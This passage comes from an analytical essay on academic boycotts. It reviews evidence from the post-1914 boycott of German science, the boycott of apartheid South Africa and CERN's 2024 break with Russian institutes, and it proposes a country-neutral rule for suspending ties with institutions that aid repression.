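papers(i, t) = β × enemy reliance(f) × after 1914(t) + scientist effect + year effect + controls + error

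Here i stands for a scientist, t for a year and f for the scientist's field and country. Enemy reliance is the share of pre-war citations that went to the enemy camp's best research, meaning the top 1% of papers by later citations. The scientist effects remove permanent differences between scientists, and the year effects remove disruption that hit everyone equally. A negative β means output fell more in fields that had depended on the enemy's best work than in fields that had depended on the best work at home.

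Before the First World War, 32% of American biochemists' citations to top research went to the future enemy camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimate implies that after 1914 the biochemists each published 0.15 fewer papers a year than if their output had changed as the biologists' did, a drop of about a third. In a field like American biochemistry, the estimated fall in the chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination was as large as the whole pre-war chance. Scientists in such fields also introduced fewer new technical terms that later appeared in patents.

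The war could have reduced output in other ways, such as by diverting chemists to weapons. The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, adjusted for deaths and fighting in each country, and compared fields only within the same camp. But they estimated the loss of output for the whole period from 1914 to 1930, so they cannot say how much of it the boycott caused. The relative fall in citations to enemy research was slightly larger during the boycott than during the war, so these citations did not recover quickly once the war ended.

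The American biochemists were on the side that imposed the boycott, so people considering one today should expect to lose something too. How much they would lose is uncertain, because a modern boycott does not stop anyone from reading papers online. The study measured harm to science and did not measure whether the boycott influenced governments. The Allied scientists mainly wanted to punish their German colleagues, who do not seem to have repented much. When the council finally invited Germany to join in 1926, the German academies declined.

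### South African universities

The academic boycott of South Africa was part of a much larger campaign of economic, cultural and sporting sanctions against apartheid. Some scholars refused to visit or collaborate, some conferences barred South Africans, and several publishers stopped supplying books. Trinity College Dublin threatened to censure or dismiss staff who collaborated with South Africans.

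Lancaster and Haricombe surveyed academics in 1990 and 1991 for *The Academic Boycott of South Africa*. They sent questionnaires to 900 academics at 21 universities, received 513 replies, and interviewed 42 of the academics. About 57% of those who replied had felt some effect from the boycott.

| Effect | Academics affected | Share of 513 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign scholars refused to visit | 155 | 30% |
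| Difficulty getting books, journals or other information | 153 | 30% |
| Conferences abroad refused attendance | 76 | 15% |
| Problems collaborating with scholars abroad | 48 | 9% |
| Foreign publishers rejected manuscripts | 31 | 6% |

Most scholars surveyed found the boycott of South Africa more of an irritation than a real obstacle. Scholars and libraries usually got what they needed through third parties in friendlier countries, though it took longer and cost more. Some academics wrote their own textbooks, which suited South African students better. The survey probably underestimates the effects, because some scholars expected rejection and never applied to conferences or submitted papers to journals abroad. Others suspected political motives whenever a paper was rejected, and many felt isolated and unjustly treated.

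Academics at the mostly Black universities were the least likely to report effects. This is some evidence against the fear that a boycott mainly hurts the people it is meant to help, but these academics may have had fewer foreign contacts to lose. The survey also didn't cover patients, who critics feared would suffer if the boycott held back medical research.

Lancaster and Haricombe concluded that the academic boycott of South Africa was more "a symbolic gesture than an effective agent of change". This goes beyond their evidence, because they surveyed academics and librarians, not ministers or voters. Even if the boycott barely slowed research, it could have added to white South Africans' sense of isolation. Its effect would be very hard to separate from those of the many other sanctions in force.

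### CERN's break with Russia

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union suspended research cooperation with Russian institutions, and about 15 major publishers stopped sales to research organisations in Russia and Belarus. The council of member governments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, did not decide until December 2023 to let its agreement with Russia expire, and all relations with Russian institutions were to end on 30 November 2024. CERN (2023) said it would keep working with Russian scientists who had posts outside Russia.

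This exception protected only some people. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Colleagues spent more than two years helping some of them find a new employer, and about 90 found one. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and would have been in danger at home. Roughly 100 PhD students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's contributions, which included 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and equipment worth 50 million francs.

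CERN did not cut ties with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, because the institute is an international organisation with a separate agreement. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, pointed out that the Dubna institute collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for obtaining or trying to obtain goods for the Russian military. According to public records, 93% of the Dubna institute's employees are from Russia. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, wanted to maintain the ties, although CERN allows no new joint projects.

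Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works in Hamburg, worried that younger scientists who can no longer come to CERN might go to China or use their skills for the Russian military. If many of them chose military work, the boycott would help the government it was meant to oppose, but nobody has counted how many have.

### Russian research since 2022

Russian researchers do less of their work with Western partners than they used to. In 2021, about 10% of Russia's research output involved American partners and about 10% involved German ones. Those shares have since fallen to 6.7% and 5.4%, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war* (2024). China became the main partner, although its links with Russia stayed about the same.

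Other figures show much less change. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) estimates that nine EU countries collaborated with Russia at a largely stable rate from 2021 to 2024. The rate fell mainly in physics and astronomy papers involving several countries, from 16.9% to 14.8%. The estimates have wide margins of error, and papers appear long after the work begins, so neither set of figures captures the full effect of CERN's decision.

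Dezhina's survey covered 1,967 of Russia's most productive researchers. About a third said that foreign journals had rejected their papers, and one in five said that foreign colleagues had refused to write a paper with them. But more reported restricted access to materials, equipment and information (73%) than damage from broken international ties (56%). Economic sanctions seem to have hurt more people than exclusion by fellow scientists. The sample leaned towards the social sciences and humanities, where researchers have fewer foreign partners, and the survey took place in the first year of the break in ties. Dezhina expects this balance to change, because Russia can find new equipment suppliers more easily than new partners at leading institutions.

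It is unclear which fields suffered most. Orlova argues that isolation did not weaken the natural sciences, which received state money and Chinese help, but badly damaged the social sciences and humanities. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) used publication records up to 2023 and found that researchers who stayed in Russia were publishing less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science, and more on domestic economic and social questions. Both could be partly right, because a sociologist can publish more at home while losing contact with colleagues abroad. Ding's trends include years before 2022, so they don't isolate the effect of the 2022 break.

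Ding also found that more than 5,500 researchers who had left Russia published from other countries in 2023. Some may have left because of sanctions and others because of the war or political repression, but publication records don't show why anyone moved. Ding's data include only two years after the invasion, too few to establish a lasting trend.

None of these studies tested whether the break influenced the Kremlin. Orlova's account contains no evidence that it encouraged restraint. She writes that the government has tied universities more closely to the war, tightened its control over them and built new partnerships with China and India. She says both the sanctions and Russia's own wartime policies sped up this change, so it is impossible to say how Russian science would have developed without the break.

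### One rule for every country

A rule that names no country can test the charge of double standards. Suppose research organisations had to cut ties with institutions in any country whose government invades another. This rule would cover Russia in 2022, but also the United States in 2003, and European research organisations did not cut off American universities after the invasion of Iraq. Supporters of the Russian break could point to differences between the wars, such as Russia's annexation of territory. They would then have to write those differences into the rule and accept the results when it is applied to later wars.

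The AAUP's condition concerns what an institution does, so it could apply to an American or Israeli university that punished lawful dissent as well as to a Russian one that banned contact with foreigners. In China, however, it might cover most universities, because they generally restrict academic freedom. Applying it strictly would lead to something close to the boycott of Chinese universities that the AAUP argued against in 2006.

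A rule narrower than excluding a whole country's scientists would work better against state misuse of research. Foreign partners would suspend cooperation with any institution that knowingly provides research, training or staff for unlawful repression. The rule would need the same safeguards as a NeurIPS rule against surveillance companies: published evidence, a chance to reply and an independent check that the work had stopped.

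In China, this rule could exclude a police college that helped collect Uyghurs' DNA, but not a mathematics institute in Shanghai. In Russia, it could exclude an institute that built tools for tracking dissidents. It could apply equally to an Israeli laboratory that helped the army search Palestinians' phone calls in bulk, or an American one that helped police illegally monitor peaceful protesters. The British union's 2005 vote was closer to this approach than the Palestinian call was, because the union cited specific events at each university. The union had also boycotted two British universities, Nottingham and Brunel, over pay and dismissals, so it was at least willing to act against institutions in its own country.

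Even a neutral rule would probably produce uneven results. Journalists and courts can expose an American laboratory's police contracts more easily than a Chinese one's, so the rule could exclude more institutions in open countries than in secretive ones. Partners could reduce this bias by treating a refusal to answer questions as a reason for suspension, as some journals did when authors could not produce consent forms. They would also have to apply the rule to institutions they depend on. According to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026), Russia still has a role in ITER, the international fusion project in France, despite EU sanctions. Such exceptions make it look as though Europe boycotts Russian science only where it can manage without it.

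The narrower rule would not justify CERN's decision, which covered nearly all Russian institutes because of their government's war. People who think research organisations should respond to an unlawful invasion would need a separate rule.
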